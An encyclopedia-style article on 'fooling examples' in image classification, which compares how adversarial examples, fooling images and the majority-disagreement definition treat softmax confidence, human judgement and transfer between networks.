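# Fooling examples: inputs on which most classifiers disagree with one, and how they are defined and counted

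## Classifiers, confidence and images made to order

In machine learning, a fooling example is an input, usually an image, that one classifier puts in a certain class but most of a chosen group of other classifiers do not. The group can be programs or people. Nikolaidis, Kristiansen and colleagues gave the term this meaning in *Learning from Higher-Layer Feature Visualizations* (2019), a preprint mainly about building small sleep-apnoea detectors without handing over patients' recordings. They adapted it from the "fooling images" that Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune described in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), pictures that people cannot recognise but that a network labels with near-certainty. The group definition rests only on the small 2019 study, which used five people, a few networks and 200 manufactured images.

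### A label for every input

A classifier is a function that takes a list of *m* numbers and returns one of *k* labels. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) write it as $f: \mathbb{R}^m \to \{1,\dots,k\}$ in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For an image, the numbers are pixel values. A 28 by 28 pixel greyscale image is a list of 784 numbers, and a 32 by 32 pixel colour image is a list of 3,072, because each colour pixel needs a red, a green and a blue value.

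A classifier is a function, so it gives a label to every input in its domain. If the labels are the digits 0 to 9, a photograph of a shoe gets a digit, and so does a blank square or television static. Designers can add a "none of these" class, but most image classifiers don't have one. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that a suitably built extra class stops a network from giving its original classes arbitrarily high scores far from the data.

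Static also makes up most of the domain. With 256 brightness levels per pixel, there are 256 to the power 784 possible pictures of 28 by 28 pixels, roughly a 1 followed by 1,888 zeros. A designer might have 60,000 real examples from which to determine the labels of all the rest.

All the inputs that get the same label make up that label's decision region, and the surfaces where regions meet are decision boundaries. Nguyen and colleagues point out that in a space with so many dimensions, a class's region may be far larger than the part its training examples occupy. Some of this spread is deliberate, because a useful classifier has to recognize an object from different viewpoints, and Szegedy and colleagues note that those images can be far apart when measured pixel by pixel. But a region that stretches far enough to include those views will also include many images that don't show the object.

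### Ground truth, datasets and types of model

Designers fit a classifier to a training set, a collection of inputs with known labels, and then measure it on a test set, which they kept out of the fitting. The known label is the ground truth. Accuracy is the share of test inputs on which the classifier's label matches it. Three image datasets come up again and again:

- MNIST holds handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels in greyscale, with 60,000 images for training.
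- CIFAR-10 holds colour photographs, 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes of animals and vehicles (frog, bird, deer, ship and so on).
- ImageNet, in the version most researchers use, has 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

Accuracy is a statement about images that resemble the dataset. Static has no ground truth, so no accuracy figure covers it.

The classifiers come in several types. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, each of which responds to a certain local pattern, such as an edge. Further layers apply filters to those responses to detect larger patterns, and the last layer gives each class a score. Fitting the network means adjusting its weights, the numbers inside the filters and layers. A support vector machine, in its simplest form, separates two classes with a flat boundary that leaves the widest possible gap to the nearest training examples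 on either side. Only those examples, called support vectors, determine the boundary's position. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each a chain of yes-or-no questions about pixel values. Each tree is fitted to a different random sample of the data, and the forest assigns the label that most trees give.

These very different classifiers mostly agree on ordinary test images. When Nikolaidis and colleagues trained all three on MNIST, the convolutional network reached 99.30% accuracy, the support vector machine 94.04% and the forest, with 100 trees, 92.12%. The network and the forest agree on at least 91% of the test digits, because their errors together cover less than 9% of them. These accuracies don't guarantee any agreement on static, where each method extends its regions in its own way.

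### What the confidence score measures

A network's last layer produces a raw score $s_i$ for each class, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2} + \dots + e^{s_k}}$$

The label is the class with the largest $p_i$, and that value is the confidence. Suppose a classifier with three classes gives an image the scores 3 for frog, 1 for bird and 0 for ship. The exponentials are about 20.09, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 23.80, so the softmax values are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The label is frog, with confidence 0.84.

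Subtracting 100 from every score doesn't change the softmax values, because only the differences between scores matter. A picture that matches all three classes badly, but frog slightly less badly, can therefore get the same 0.84 as a good picture of a frog. Doubling the original scores to 6, 2 and 0 raises the confidence to 0.98. Confidence therefore measures how far the winning class is ahead of the others on the list, and is a poor guide to whether any of them fits the picture.

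In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) measured classifiers' confidence on noise images. They made the images from random pixels and from real training images with the pixels shuffled, then blurred them and restored their contrast. A network trained on CIFAR-10 had an average confidence of 0.949 on real test images and 0.825 on the noise. A network trained on MNIST averaged 0.991 on real test images and 0.463 on the noise. The lowest possible confidence with ten classes is 0.1, so even the MNIST network was well above the minimum on noise, though it separated real images from noise far better than the CIFAR-10 network did.

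The same paper proves a stronger result about networks built from ReLUs, units that pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Multiplying all the pixel values of almost any image by a growing factor makes such a network's confidence approach 1. This happens because the network divides the input space into finitely many pieces, and inside each piece every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Once the factor is large enough, the image stays inside a single piece, so each score changes along a straight line and the score with the largest slope exceeds the others by a margin that grows without limit. The proof needs only the mild condition that no two classes have identical slopes.

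Hein and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to images, because pixel values are bounded. They tried the construction anyway, scaling up random noise until the confidence reached 99.9% and then forcing the pixel values back into the legal range. Confidence stayed above 95% for 99.9% of the resulting images on CIFAR-10 and 98.7% on MNIST.

Not all classifiers behave this way. Hein and colleagues also prove that radial basis function networks, whose scores fade with distance from the training examples, have nearly equal confidence in every class far from the data. Training can also reduce confidence on noise. When they added noise images to the training set and penalised confident answers on them, the CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on noise dropped to 0.100, the minimum possible, while its test error stayed at 8.87%. A deliberate search near the noise images still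 found inputs with an average confidence of 0.985. Training against that kind of search lowered this average to 0.112.

Recent work also shows a difference between inputs that happen to be strange and inputs that somebody searched for. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) tested how well confidence alone separates familiar images from others, measured as the chance that a random familiar image has higher confidence than a random image from the other set. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Confidence was quite useful for photographs of house numbers, which the networks had not trained on, scoring 0.890. It scored 0.023 for images that an attacker had optimised to cause errors, changing no pixel value by more than 8/255 of its range. In nearly every pair, the attacked image had higher confidence than the clean one, because the optimisation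 had raised the score of the wrong class.

### Activation maximisation

The standard way to search for an input on purpose is activation maximisation. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced it as a way to find out what a unit inside a network responds to. Training holds the images fixed and adjusts the weights; activation maximisation holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image. In their notation, with $h_{ij}(\theta, x)$ for the response of unit *i* in layer *j* to the image *x* and θ for the trained weights, the goal is

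$$x^* = \arg\max_{\|x\| = \rho} h_{ij}(\theta, x)$$

The condition under the "max" fixes the overall size of the image at ρ. Without it, the search could often raise the response just by turning up the brightness and contrast. Applied to a classifier's output, in the form that matters here, the procedure goes like this:

1. Choose an output unit, say the one for "frog".
2. Start from noise, with every pixel drawn at random.
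3. Compute the gradient, which gives for each pixel the direction and rate at which a small change would raise the frog score. Move all the pixels a little way in that direction.
4. Repeat until the confidence in "frog" passes a threshold, for instance 0.99, then stop and keep the image.

The method took a few years to reach this form. Erhan and colleagues applied it to hidden units, in the middle of the network, and stopped when the response no longer rose by much. They started from nine random images per unit and were surprised to end mostly at roughly the same pattern. This no longer happened when the images were 20 by 20 pixels instead of 12 by 12. Nguyen and colleagues applied gradient steps to the output units of an ImageNet network, starting from the average training image plus a little noise and continuing until the confidence was 99.99%. The resulting images were mostly unrecognisable.

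Nikolaidis and colleagues used a second network, the generator, to turn a short list of random numbers into an image. Their search adjusted the generator's weights instead of the pixels. They borrowed this design from *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, where the generator had first learned what natural images look like and produced images that looked almost real. Nikolaidis and colleagues left out that prior knowledge because they wanted to explore the classifier's regions without restricting the search to realistic pictures. The search stopped once the target class had the highest output and its confidence exceeded the threshold.

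How the pictures look depends a lot on the constraints that the researcher adds. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) got clearer images from the same basic idea by penalising unnatural pixel patterns, and Nguyen and colleagues found that such a penalty made their images more recognisable but slightly lowered the classifier's confidence. An unreadable picture shows that the region for "frog" contains unreadable pictures, but not whether it also contains readable ones. The pictures all have high confidence because the search discards any below the threshold.

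The search does not need gradients either. *SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) starts from a black canvas, changes one random pixel at a time and keeps the changes that raise the classifier's confidence. This is enough to get near-certain labels from much newer ImageNet classifiers.

### One image and six labels

An invented example will help to distinguish the later definitions. A convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 labels 86.72% of the test images correctly, the same accuracy as the network that Nikolaidis and colleagues used. It is the reference classifier, whose decisions the others have to match. Activation maximisation on its frog unit produces a 32-by-32-pixel picture of green and brown smears, which the network labels as a frog with a confidence of 0.99. A panel of five people then looks at the picture, and each person has to pick one of the ten CIFAR-10 labels, with no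 option to decline.

| Who labels the image | Label |
|---|---|
| Reference classifier | frog |
| Panel member A | frog |
| Panel member B | bird |
| Panel member C | bird |
| Panel member D | deer |
| Panel member E | ship |

Four of the five reject "frog", though no more than two of them choose the same alternative. The labels are made up, but the proportion is realistic. In the Oslo study, five people agreed with the reference network on 16% to 40% of the images made this way. The average was 28%, or about one or two people in five for a typical image.

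The picture isn't a photograph of anything, so there is no ground truth by which the reference classifier's label could be wrong. Person A agrees with the classifier, and B, C, D and E don't agree among themselves. A panel of five other convolutional networks might well have agreed with the classifier. If the picture is a fooling example, it is one relative to somebody's labels, and whose labels to use must be settled first.

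## Adversarial examples and fooling images: one classifier against a human standard

Adversarial examples and fooling images are the two older notions, and both take people's labels as the standard. But the papers that introduced them describe no test with human judges. For adversarial examples, the researchers reused the label of an existing image, and for fooling images they relied on their own judgement that nobody could recognise the picture.

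### A small change to a labelled image

Szegedy and colleagues introduced adversarial examples in 2013. They start from an image *x* that the classifier *f* labels correctly, choose a wrong label *l*, and look for the smallest change *r* that produces it:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

The problem is to minimise the length of *r*, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The first condition is that the classifier gives the wrong label, and the second is that every pixel value stays in the legal range. An exact solution is hard to compute for a neural network, so Szegedy and colleagues computed an approximate one.

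The formula includes no human judgment or ground truth; both come from the starting image. A person labelled *x* when the dataset was built, and Szegedy and colleagues assume that a change too small to notice does not change which object the picture shows. The altered image therefore keeps the original label, and the classifier is wrong if it gives any other.

That assumption is very safe when the change is tiny. For AlexNet, a convolutional network for ImageNet, the average change over 64 images was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 256 brightness levels. AlexNet labelled every altered picture in the published figure as an ostrich. The assumption becomes less safe as the change grows, because a large enough change can turn a 3 into a real 8.

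The green and brown picture that the network labelled as a frog can't be an adversarial example in this sense, because the noise it started from had no label to carry over.

Later papers sometimes also credit the 2013 paper with the finding on unrecognisable images. *Fitted Learning* (Kardan and Stanley, 2016) cites both it and Nguyen and colleagues for the finding that networks assign noise-like images to a class with over 99% confidence, but only Nguyen and colleagues showed this. The closest result in the 2013 paper is that a classifier correctly labelled 51% of a set of MNIST digits under random noise so heavy that people can hardly read them. This is almost the opposite of fooling, because the digits have known labels and the classifier gets about half of them right where people struggle.

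### Transfer between networks

An adversarial example transfers if it also misleads a classifier it wasn't made for. Szegedy and colleagues measured transfer only on MNIST with non-convolutional models. Three of their six models were linear classifiers, which score each digit by a weighted sum of the pixels. These three differed in how strongly training penalised large weights. Two others were small networks with two hidden layers, and the last was a classifier on top of an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input. Szegedy and colleagues altered the training images until one model got all of them wrong, then showed the altered images to the other five.

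The error rates on the other models ran from 2% to 87.1%, but much of that range has little to do with how well the images transfer. The linear classifier with the heaviest penalty already misclassified 21.2% of the unaltered training images, so its 21.1% error rate on images made for one of the small networks shows no transfer. The highest rates came from images made for the two linear classifiers with heavier penalties, which needed larger changes than the rest, averaging 0.10 and 0.14 against 0.058 to 0.086. The two small networks give a cleaner comparison because neither made any errors on the unaltered images. Each misclassified some of the images made for the other, 6.6% in one direction and 20.3% in the other, while larger random noise caused no errors in either, which indicates real but modest transfer.

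Szegedy and colleagues also tested whether transfer depends on shared training data. They split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves, trained two networks of different sizes on the first half, and trained a copy of the smaller design on the second. Test images altered to mislead the smaller network caused 26.2% errors in the larger network, which had the same training data, and 5.9% in the copy, which had different data. The copy's ordinary test error was 2.1%, so the altered images added about four percentage points. The two rates rose to 98% and 43% when the changes were enlarged from about 0.06 to 0.1, so a transfer rate is hard to interpret without the size of the change.

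In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed an explanation for both the errors and the transfer. A linear classifier's score is a weighted sum over *n* pixels. If every pixel moves by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by ε*mn*, where *m* is the average size of a weight. The rise therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though each pixel changes by only ε. If *m* is 0.1 and ε is 0.01, the score rises by 0.78 for an MNIST image and by 3.07 for a CIFAR-10 image. In the earlier example, where frog scored 3 and bird scored 1, adding 3.07 to the bird score would have put bird ahead.

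Goodfellow and colleagues argue that most neural networks behave nearly linearly because designers choose parts that are easy to train. They also argue that networks trained on the same task learn similar weights, so a change that pushes one network towards a wrong label tends to push the others towards the same label. To test this, they made adversarial images for a deep network and showed them to a linear classifier and a radial basis function network. On images that the deep network got wrong, the linear classifier gave the same wrong label 54.6% of the time and the radial basis function network 16.0%. On images that the deep network and the other model both got wrong, their labels matched 84.6% of the time for the linear classifier and 54.3% for the radial basis function network. Random guessing among the nine wrong digits would give 11%. Goodfellow and colleagues say that linearity doesn't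 account for all of the shared mistakes.

The explanation fits larger networks less well. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) took 100 ImageNet photographs that five networks all labelled correctly and altered them to cause errors in one network at a time. The other networks each mislabelled between 61% and 95% of the altered photographs. But the gradients of the different networks pointed in unrelated directions, which doesn't fit the idea that the networks share nearly the same weights. Their decision boundaries, however, were in similar positions.

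Those high rates also required large changes, averaging about 23 brightness levels, roughly fourteen times the average in the 2013 AlexNet examples. Versions with changes below two levels fooled the network they were made for but didn't transfer well to others.

Liu and colleagues distinguished two outcomes. An altered photograph of a dog may lead a second network to give some wrong label, or to give the same wrong label as the first network. The first outcome was common. When the researcher had picked the wrong label in advance, images made with earlier methods almost never led the second network to give that same label. This became frequent only when Liu and colleagues made images to fool several networks at once. A definition that counts matching labels, such as the one for panels, depends on the rarer outcome.

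### Images evolved for high confidence

Nguyen and colleagues made fooling images without starting from a photograph. Their definition requires that people can't recognise the image, but they use two versions of this condition without distinguishing them. In some sentences it means that people can recognise nothing in the picture, and in others only that they wouldn't assign it to the network's class. A picture that everyone sees as a bird and the network classifies as a frog would meet only the looser condition.

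They hadn't set out to make unrecognisable pictures, and write that they had hoped for recognisable ones. Their main tool was an evolutionary search. The program keeps the best image so far for each class, makes random alterations to one of them, and lets the new version replace the champion of any class in which the network gives it higher confidence. They ran this with two ways of storing an image:

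- In the direct encoding, the image is a list of pixel values that starts as static, and the alterations change individual values.
- In the indirect encoding, a small function called a compositional pattern-producing network computes each pixel's colour from its position. Its building blocks include sine waves and bell curves, so the pictures tend to be symmetrical or repetitive.

The indirect encoding can produce recognisable pictures. Visitors to the website Picbreeder had used it to breed images by picking the ones they liked, and an ImageNet network's label often matched the name the visitors had given. So the encoding alone can't explain why the search guided by a network's confidence mostly produced unrecognisable images.

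On MNIST, the search was quick with either encoding. The network had an error rate of 0.94% on real digits, and after 200 generations its median confidence in the evolved images was 99.99%. The directly encoded images looked like static. The patterned ones somewhat resembled digits in their details. Many of the images for 1 had vertical bars, and many of those for 2 had a horizontal bar in the lower half.

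The ImageNet classifier was harder to fool. Nguyen and colleagues used a version of AlexNet that mislabelled 42.6% of real photographs. After 20,000 generations, the directly encoded images had a median confidence of only 21.59%, and the search reached 99% in 45 of the 1,000 classes. The patterned images reached a median of 88.11% in 5,000 generations, close to the network's median confidence on real photographs it labelled correctly. *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* gives that median as 86.7%, and the median for all real photographs as 60.3%.

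The abstract illustrates 99.99% confidence with static that a network labels as a lion. That confidence was typical on MNIST, but on ImageNet the search from static reached even 99% for fewer than one class in twenty. Gradient ascent did reach 99.99% on ImageNet.

The patterned images often contain pieces of the right object. The one for "baseball" has red stitching on a white background, and the one for "starfish" has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water. Many images repeat such a piece many times. When Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies, the network's confidence often fell slightly. Since real photographs rarely repeat part of an object this way, they conclude that the network responds more to small and medium-sized features than to an object's overall arrangement.

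The search for fooling images did worst on cats and dogs, which ImageNet divides into many breeds. The paper gives two possible explanations. One is that the network had seen more training pictures of these animals and had learned them better. The other is that softmax confidences sum to one, so an image can't get high confidence as one breed of spaniel if it scores nearly as high as another. If the second is right, the low confidence came from having many similar labels, and the network was no better at rejecting nonsense.

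The percentages were measured on AlexNet and the MNIST network, which are now outdated. The basic finding still held in 2025, when the pixel-by-pixel search by Gupta, Adami and Dolson worked on much newer classifiers.

### The same image on a twin network

A picture that fools one network might exploit an accident of its training. To find out, Nguyen and colleagues trained pairs of networks with the same design and the same data, which differed only in their random starting weights. They evolved patterned images on each twin and showed them to the other, 300 images per network for MNIST and 1,000 per network for ImageNet. The *Supplementary Material* gives these averages over the two directions:

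| Result on the other twin | MNIST | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Same label | 46.0% | 64.4% |
| Same label, both with very high confidence | 27.3% | 6.1% |
| Original network more confident, among images with the same label | 92.2% | 96.6% |

The threshold for "very high" is 99% in the caption but 99.99% in the text. The difference could matter because only 6.1% of the ImageNet images pass.

Both figures in the first row are far above chance, which is 10% for ten digits and 0.1% for 1,000 ImageNet classes, so the networks in each pair had evidently learned some of the same features. But the MNIST networks agreed on only 46% of the evolved images, while they must agree on roughly 98% of real digits, since each mislabels about 1% of them. The ImageNet figure of 64.4% is harder to interpret. A network that gets 42.6% of real photographs wrong may also disagree with the other network on many of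 them, and the supplement doesn't report their agreement rate on photographs.

Agreement dropped much further between networks of different designs. AlexNet gave the same label as GoogLeNet to 20.7% of the images evolved on GoogLeNet, and GoogLeNet matched AlexNet on 17.3% of those evolved on AlexNet. The network a fooling image was made for can therefore label it with near-certain confidence whether most other networks give it a different label or all of them give it the same one. Nguyen and colleagues' definition does not distinguish between these two cases.

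They also evolved images against AlexNet, GoogLeNet and CaffeNet together, using the average of the three networks' confidences. After 4,000 generations, the search had found images with at least 90% average confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes, and the median over all classes was 65.2%. Adding networks made fooling harder but did not prevent it. CaffeNet is a close relative of AlexNet, so the group was less varied than three separate designs would be.

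### Retraining with fooling images

An obvious remedy is to train on the images that fooled the network. Nguyen and colleagues added these images to the dataset under a new "fooling images" label, trained a new network on the enlarged dataset and ran the search again.

On MNIST, retraining with fooling images as an extra class did not prevent fooling. Each network learned to reject the earlier fooling images, but the search found new ones. The researchers started with 6,000 fooling images and added 1,000 in each round until they had fifteen networks, by which point the extra class made up about a quarter of the training images. Median confidence in the new fooling images fell in some rounds, to 72.52% for the fourth network and 76.13% for the seventh, but was back at 99.15% for the fifteenth.

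Adding a class for fooling images worked much better on ImageNet than on handwritten digits. Nguyen and colleagues put 9,000 fooling images into a 1,001st class, about seven times the number in an ordinary class, and the median confidence in newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. The network's error rate on the original validation photographs stayed at 42.6%. They suspect that patterned images are easier to tell apart from photographs than from handwritten digits, which also consist of a few strokes on a plain background.

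In a further test, the retrained network put 45 of 70 recognisable Picbreeder images into the fooling class, which supports that explanation. So the network had learned to detect pictures that came from a pattern-producing function, whether or not people could recognise them. Retraining was a useful defence against one kind of search, but it didn't teach the network to apply the human standard in the definition.

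### Who judged the images unrecognisable

Nguyen and colleagues do not describe any experiment in which people tried to recognise the images. They state that a person who didn't know the class would not assign the image to it, which readers can judge from the figures. The closest thing to an outside judgment came from an art competition at the University of Wyoming, which accepted a selection of the images and gave it an award, but the jury's task was not to identify what they showed.

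This hardly matters for the static, because people are unlikely to see a lion in it, but it matters more for the patterned images. Nguyen and colleagues concede that some of these resemble their class once you know the label, and print evolved images of a baseball, a matchstick, a ping-pong ball and sunglasses next to real photographs. A person who sees red stitching on white may well say "baseball" only if it's on a list of possible answers. Whether such a picture counts as a fooling image would then depend on how the question was asked, which the definition leaves open. Other researchers have since asked people to label such images, and their results belong with the evidence on human panels.

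### The rubbish class

Goodfellow and colleagues placed fooling images in an older category, the "rubbish class", which they define as degenerate inputs that a person would assign to none of the categories in the training set. In a KDnuggets guest post, *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow distinguishes fooling images, as an instance of rubbish, from adversarial examples, which are slightly modified real examples.

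Goodfellow and colleagues define an error more exactly than the fooling-image paper does. A good classifier should spread its confidence almost evenly over the classes when it gets a rubbish input, so they count it as an error if any class receives more than 0.5. Their inputs are images whose pixel values are all drawn from a normal distribution, so no human has to judge them.

They fed 10,000 such images to several MNIST classifiers. A deep network made errors on 98.35% of them, with an average confidence of 92.8% in those errors. A linear classifier made errors on 59.8%, so the weakness isn't limited to deep networks. A radial basis function network made none. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network made errors on 93.4% of 1,000 random images.

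These rates look worse than those of Hein and colleagues, whose MNIST network had an average confidence of only 0.463 on noise. The networks differ, and the noise probably does too. Hein and colleagues used only valid pixel values, from 0 to 1, whereas about two thirds of the values in a standard normal distribution lie outside that range. If Goodfellow and colleagues left those values outside it, their images were further from the data than any real picture could be, and confidence tends to rise with that distance.

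Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that evolutionary search was unnecessary, except perhaps on ImageNet, and that the intricate patterns in the fooling images came from the search method. Nguyen and colleagues' results from static partly support this, since the MNIST search succeeded within 50 generations and the ImageNet search mostly failed after 20,000. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge, though, that finding an image for a particular class is harder than finding one for any class. Of their MNIST network's errors on noise, 45.3% were 5s and none were 8s. On CIFAR-10, 49.7% were frogs, and five of the ten classes never came up. A network can thus favor one class when it misclassifies static, and two networks that favor the same class would agree on a lot of static even if nothing in the images resembled that class.

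They also trained a network to make no errors on random images without losing accuracy on real ones, but it still failed on random images that they had nudged towards a chosen class. Retraining had the same weakness in Nguyen and colleagues' MNIST experiment. The network rejected the fooling images it had been trained on but accepted new ones that a search had found.

### "Unrecognisable" as an answer

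Zhang, Chen and Qian (2023), in *Fooling Examples*, wrote the human judge into the definition. They use three functions. The classifier *f* gives one of its *k* labels. The human judge *h* gives a label from a longer list or answers "unk", for unrecognisable. An oracle *o* gives the true answer, which can also be "unk". An adversarial example is then an image for which

$$f(x) \neq h(x) = o(x), \qquad h(x) \in \{1,\dots,k\}$$

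and a fooling example is one for which

$$f(x) \neq h(x) = o(x) = \text{unk}$$

People correctly identify the object in an adversarial example, and the classifier has a label for that object. For a fooling image, the correct answer is that there is nothing to recognise. This human standard removes the ambiguity in the older definition, because an image that people confidently take for a bird is not a fooling example even if the network labels it a frog. It also provides a ground truth for images of static, which otherwise have none.

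The definition is very broad. The classifier has no "unk" among its labels, so its answer always differs from "unk". Every image that people rightly call unrecognisable is therefore a fooling example for every such classifier, including static that a ten-class network labels with a confidence of 0.11. Zhang and colleagues mention that high confidence often accompanies fooling, but their formula doesn't require it. Their experiments use a stricter test, in which the network has to give the label they chose beforehand.

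Zhang and colleagues also write that, to the best of their knowledge, their paper is the first to propose the concept of "fooling examples". However, the term was at least eight years old. Nguyen and colleagues used it in the abstract of their 2015 paper as the more general name for fooling images, and Nikolaidis and colleagues redefined it in 2019 for a group of classifiers. Zhang and colleagues cite the 2015 paper as the closest earlier work, but only for "fooling images". The new part of their definition is the explicit "unrecognisable" answer.

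The researchers began with an image that shows nothing, either random noise or a plain black or white canvas. A program then changed each pixel by at most 32 of the 255 brightness steps until an ImageNet network gave the image the chosen label, one of 1,000 possible labels. This worked nearly every time on the network the program had access to. To measure transfer, the researchers made the images against three networks jointly and tested them on a fourth, which the program had never used. The table gives the share of images to which the fourth network assigned the chosen label.

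| Starting image | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | DenseNet-121 | VGG16 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All black | 72.2% | 31.4% | 84.3% | 71.3% | 64.8% |
| Bell-curve noise | 26.5% | 42.4% | 68.2% | 52.8% | 47.5% |
| All white | 37.8% | 19.3% | 60.5% | 56.0% | 43.4% |
| Uniform noise | 5.2% | 8.6% | 16.6% | 2.3% | 8.2% |

An average of 64.8% for one exact label out of 1,000 is far higher than the roughly 20% that Nguyen and colleagues found between AlexNet and GoogLeNet. Most of the increase comes from the method, which Zhang and colleagues designed for transfer. Ordinary gradient ascent against the same three networks averaged 39.0% from black canvases and 0.5% from uniform noise. Using several networks also helped, as did the choice of network. Images made from black canvases on ResNet-50 alone got the chosen label from DenseNet-121 66.5% of the time, but images made on Inception-v3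 alone never got above 4.5% on any other network. A group of classifiers could therefore look easy or hard to fool depending on which networks it includes.

Zhang and colleagues also tested images made against all four networks on a commercial service, Google's Cloud Vision. They report success for 63.4% of the images made from black canvases and 0.2% of those made from uniform noise. The criterion for this test was lenient. The service returns up to ten labels, and an image counted as a success if any one of them was close in meaning to the target. For example, "animal" counted for an image whose target was "shark".

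Zhang and colleagues describe no trial with people. They reason that the starting image is unrecognisable and the change is small, so the result must be unrecognisable too. Szegedy and colleagues relied on the same kind of reasoning, but their change was much smaller. A shape 32 steps brighter than a black background has an eighth of full brightness, which is dim but probably visible to a person. If the program had drawn something like a hammer, a person might name it. The same shape would be much harder to find in uniform noise, where neighbouring pixels can differ by the whole range. The images that transferred best may therefore include some that people could recognise, and those wouldn't be fooling examples by Zhang and colleagues' own definition.

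The definition has a single function *h* for all of humanity but no rule for combining different people's answers, so even a trial would not settle the value of *h* when people disagree. For example, if the five people who looked at the green and brown picture had been free to decline, three might have answered "unrecognisable" while one still said "frog" and one said "bird".

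## The majority-disagreement definition

Zhang and colleagues' definition does not cover images that people disagree about. In 2019, Nikolaidis and colleagues had already proposed a way to handle disagreement. The researcher picks a panel of judges beforehand, and an input is a fooling example if more than half of them label it differently from the reference classifier.

### The definition, symbol by symbol

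Definition 4.1 in the 2019 preprint uses *X* for the set of possible inputs and *Y* for the set of labels. The reference classifier is *h*, the letter that Zhang and colleagues used for their human judge. The panel is $S = \{h_1, \dots, h_N\}$, and each of its *N* members is a function from *X* to *Y*. An input $x_s$ is a fooling example for *S* if

$$h(x_s) = l \quad \text{and} \quad |S_c| > \frac{N}{2}, \qquad \text{where } S_c = \{h_i \in S \mid h_i(x_s) = c \neq l,\ c \in Y\}$$

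- $h \notin S$ is a background condition. The reference classifier can't sit on the panel, where it would always agree with itself.
- $h(x_s) = l$ means that the reference classifier gives the input the label *l*. The label doesn't have to be correct.
- $S_c$ contains the panel members who give a label *c* from the list other than *l*.
- $|S_c| > N/2$ means that these members make up more than half of the panel. Exactly half isn't enough.

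The green and brown picture is a fooling example for that panel under this definition, because four of the five people, more than half, rejected "frog".

The preprint has two notation slips. Its definition uses $h_1$ for a panel member, but elsewhere $h_1$ is the reference classifier. The formula for $S_c$ has *x* where it should have $x_s$.

### The competence threshold

Panel members also have to be good at the task. The researcher chooses a test set $D_T$, a performance measure *m* between 0 and 1 (such as accuracy), and a threshold *A*. Every member $h_i$ must satisfy $m(h_i, D_T) > A$.

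Without the condition, nearly every input could count as a fooling example simply because the panel couldn't do the task. If five members each picked one of ten labels at random, at least three of them would disagree with the reference classifier 99.1% of the time.

Nikolaidis and colleagues never give a value for the threshold *A*. The two networks and five people on their panel scored between 84% and 93% on real photographs, so any threshold below 84% would have admitted them all.

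The condition applies to the panel but not to the reference classifier. Suppose *h* labels everything as a frog. Nine tenths of the CIFAR-10 test photographs show something else, and a competent panel would disagree with *h* on nearly all of those. About 90% of the real photographs would then count as fooling examples because of *h*'s errors. The researchers used an accurate reference classifier, but the definition doesn't require one.

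The threshold also tests the members only on ordinary images, while the definition applies to any input at all, including static.

### One shared wrong label or several

The formula for $S_c$ is ambiguous because *c* could be one fixed label or could vary from member to member. On the strict reading, more than half of the panel must give the same wrong label. On the loose reading, more than half must give some label other than *l*, and they needn't agree with each other. The readings give different answers when a panel scatters its votes, as in these invented cases where the reference classifier's label is "frog":

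| Labels from the five members | Strict reading | Loose reading |
|---|---|---|
| bird, bird, bird, deer, frog | Fooling example | Fooling example |
| frog, bird, bird, deer, ship | Not one | Fooling example |
| bird, cat, deer, horse, ship | Not one | Fooling example |
| frog, frog, frog, bird, bird | Not one | Not one |

In the third row, the clearest case, all five members reject "frog", but the picture isn't a fooling example on the strict reading because no two members agree on another label.

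Nikolaidis and colleagues almost certainly meant the loose reading. Right after the formula, they explain that there is a fooling example if "the majority of S disagrees with h", and they don't mention a common alternative. They also wanted to measure how hard it is for the panel to identify the reference classifier's decision, and a panel that scatters its votes fails at this just as much as one that agrees on "bird". The only evidence for the strict reading is the subscript in $S_c$, which slightly favours it because it suggests a separate set for each class *c*.

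The two readings give very different counts when the classifiers rarely agree. For the five random guessers, 99.1% of inputs are fooling examples on the loose reading and 7.7% on the strict one. With only two classes, as in the sleep-apnoea task, the readings are equivalent because classifiers that disagree with one label must all give the other.

### What the definition leaves out

The definition doesn't use ground truth. Neither *h* nor the panel has to be right, and the input doesn't need a correct label.

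The majority-disagreement definition also has no confidence requirement. An image that *h* labels as a frog can be a fooling example whether *h*'s confidence is 0.11 or 0.99. Kardan and Stanley had earlier defined a fooling example for a single network, as an input from outside the data distribution that the network classifies with high confidence. Their definition excludes ordinary photographs, but the majority-disagreement definition allows them, and Nikolaidis and colleagues counted the fooling examples among ordinary test photographs for comparison.

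The definition also doesn't depend on whether anyone can recognise the image. A sharp photograph of a frog is a fooling example if *h* labels it a ship and the panel labels it a frog, while an image of static isn't one if the panel gives it the same label as *h*.

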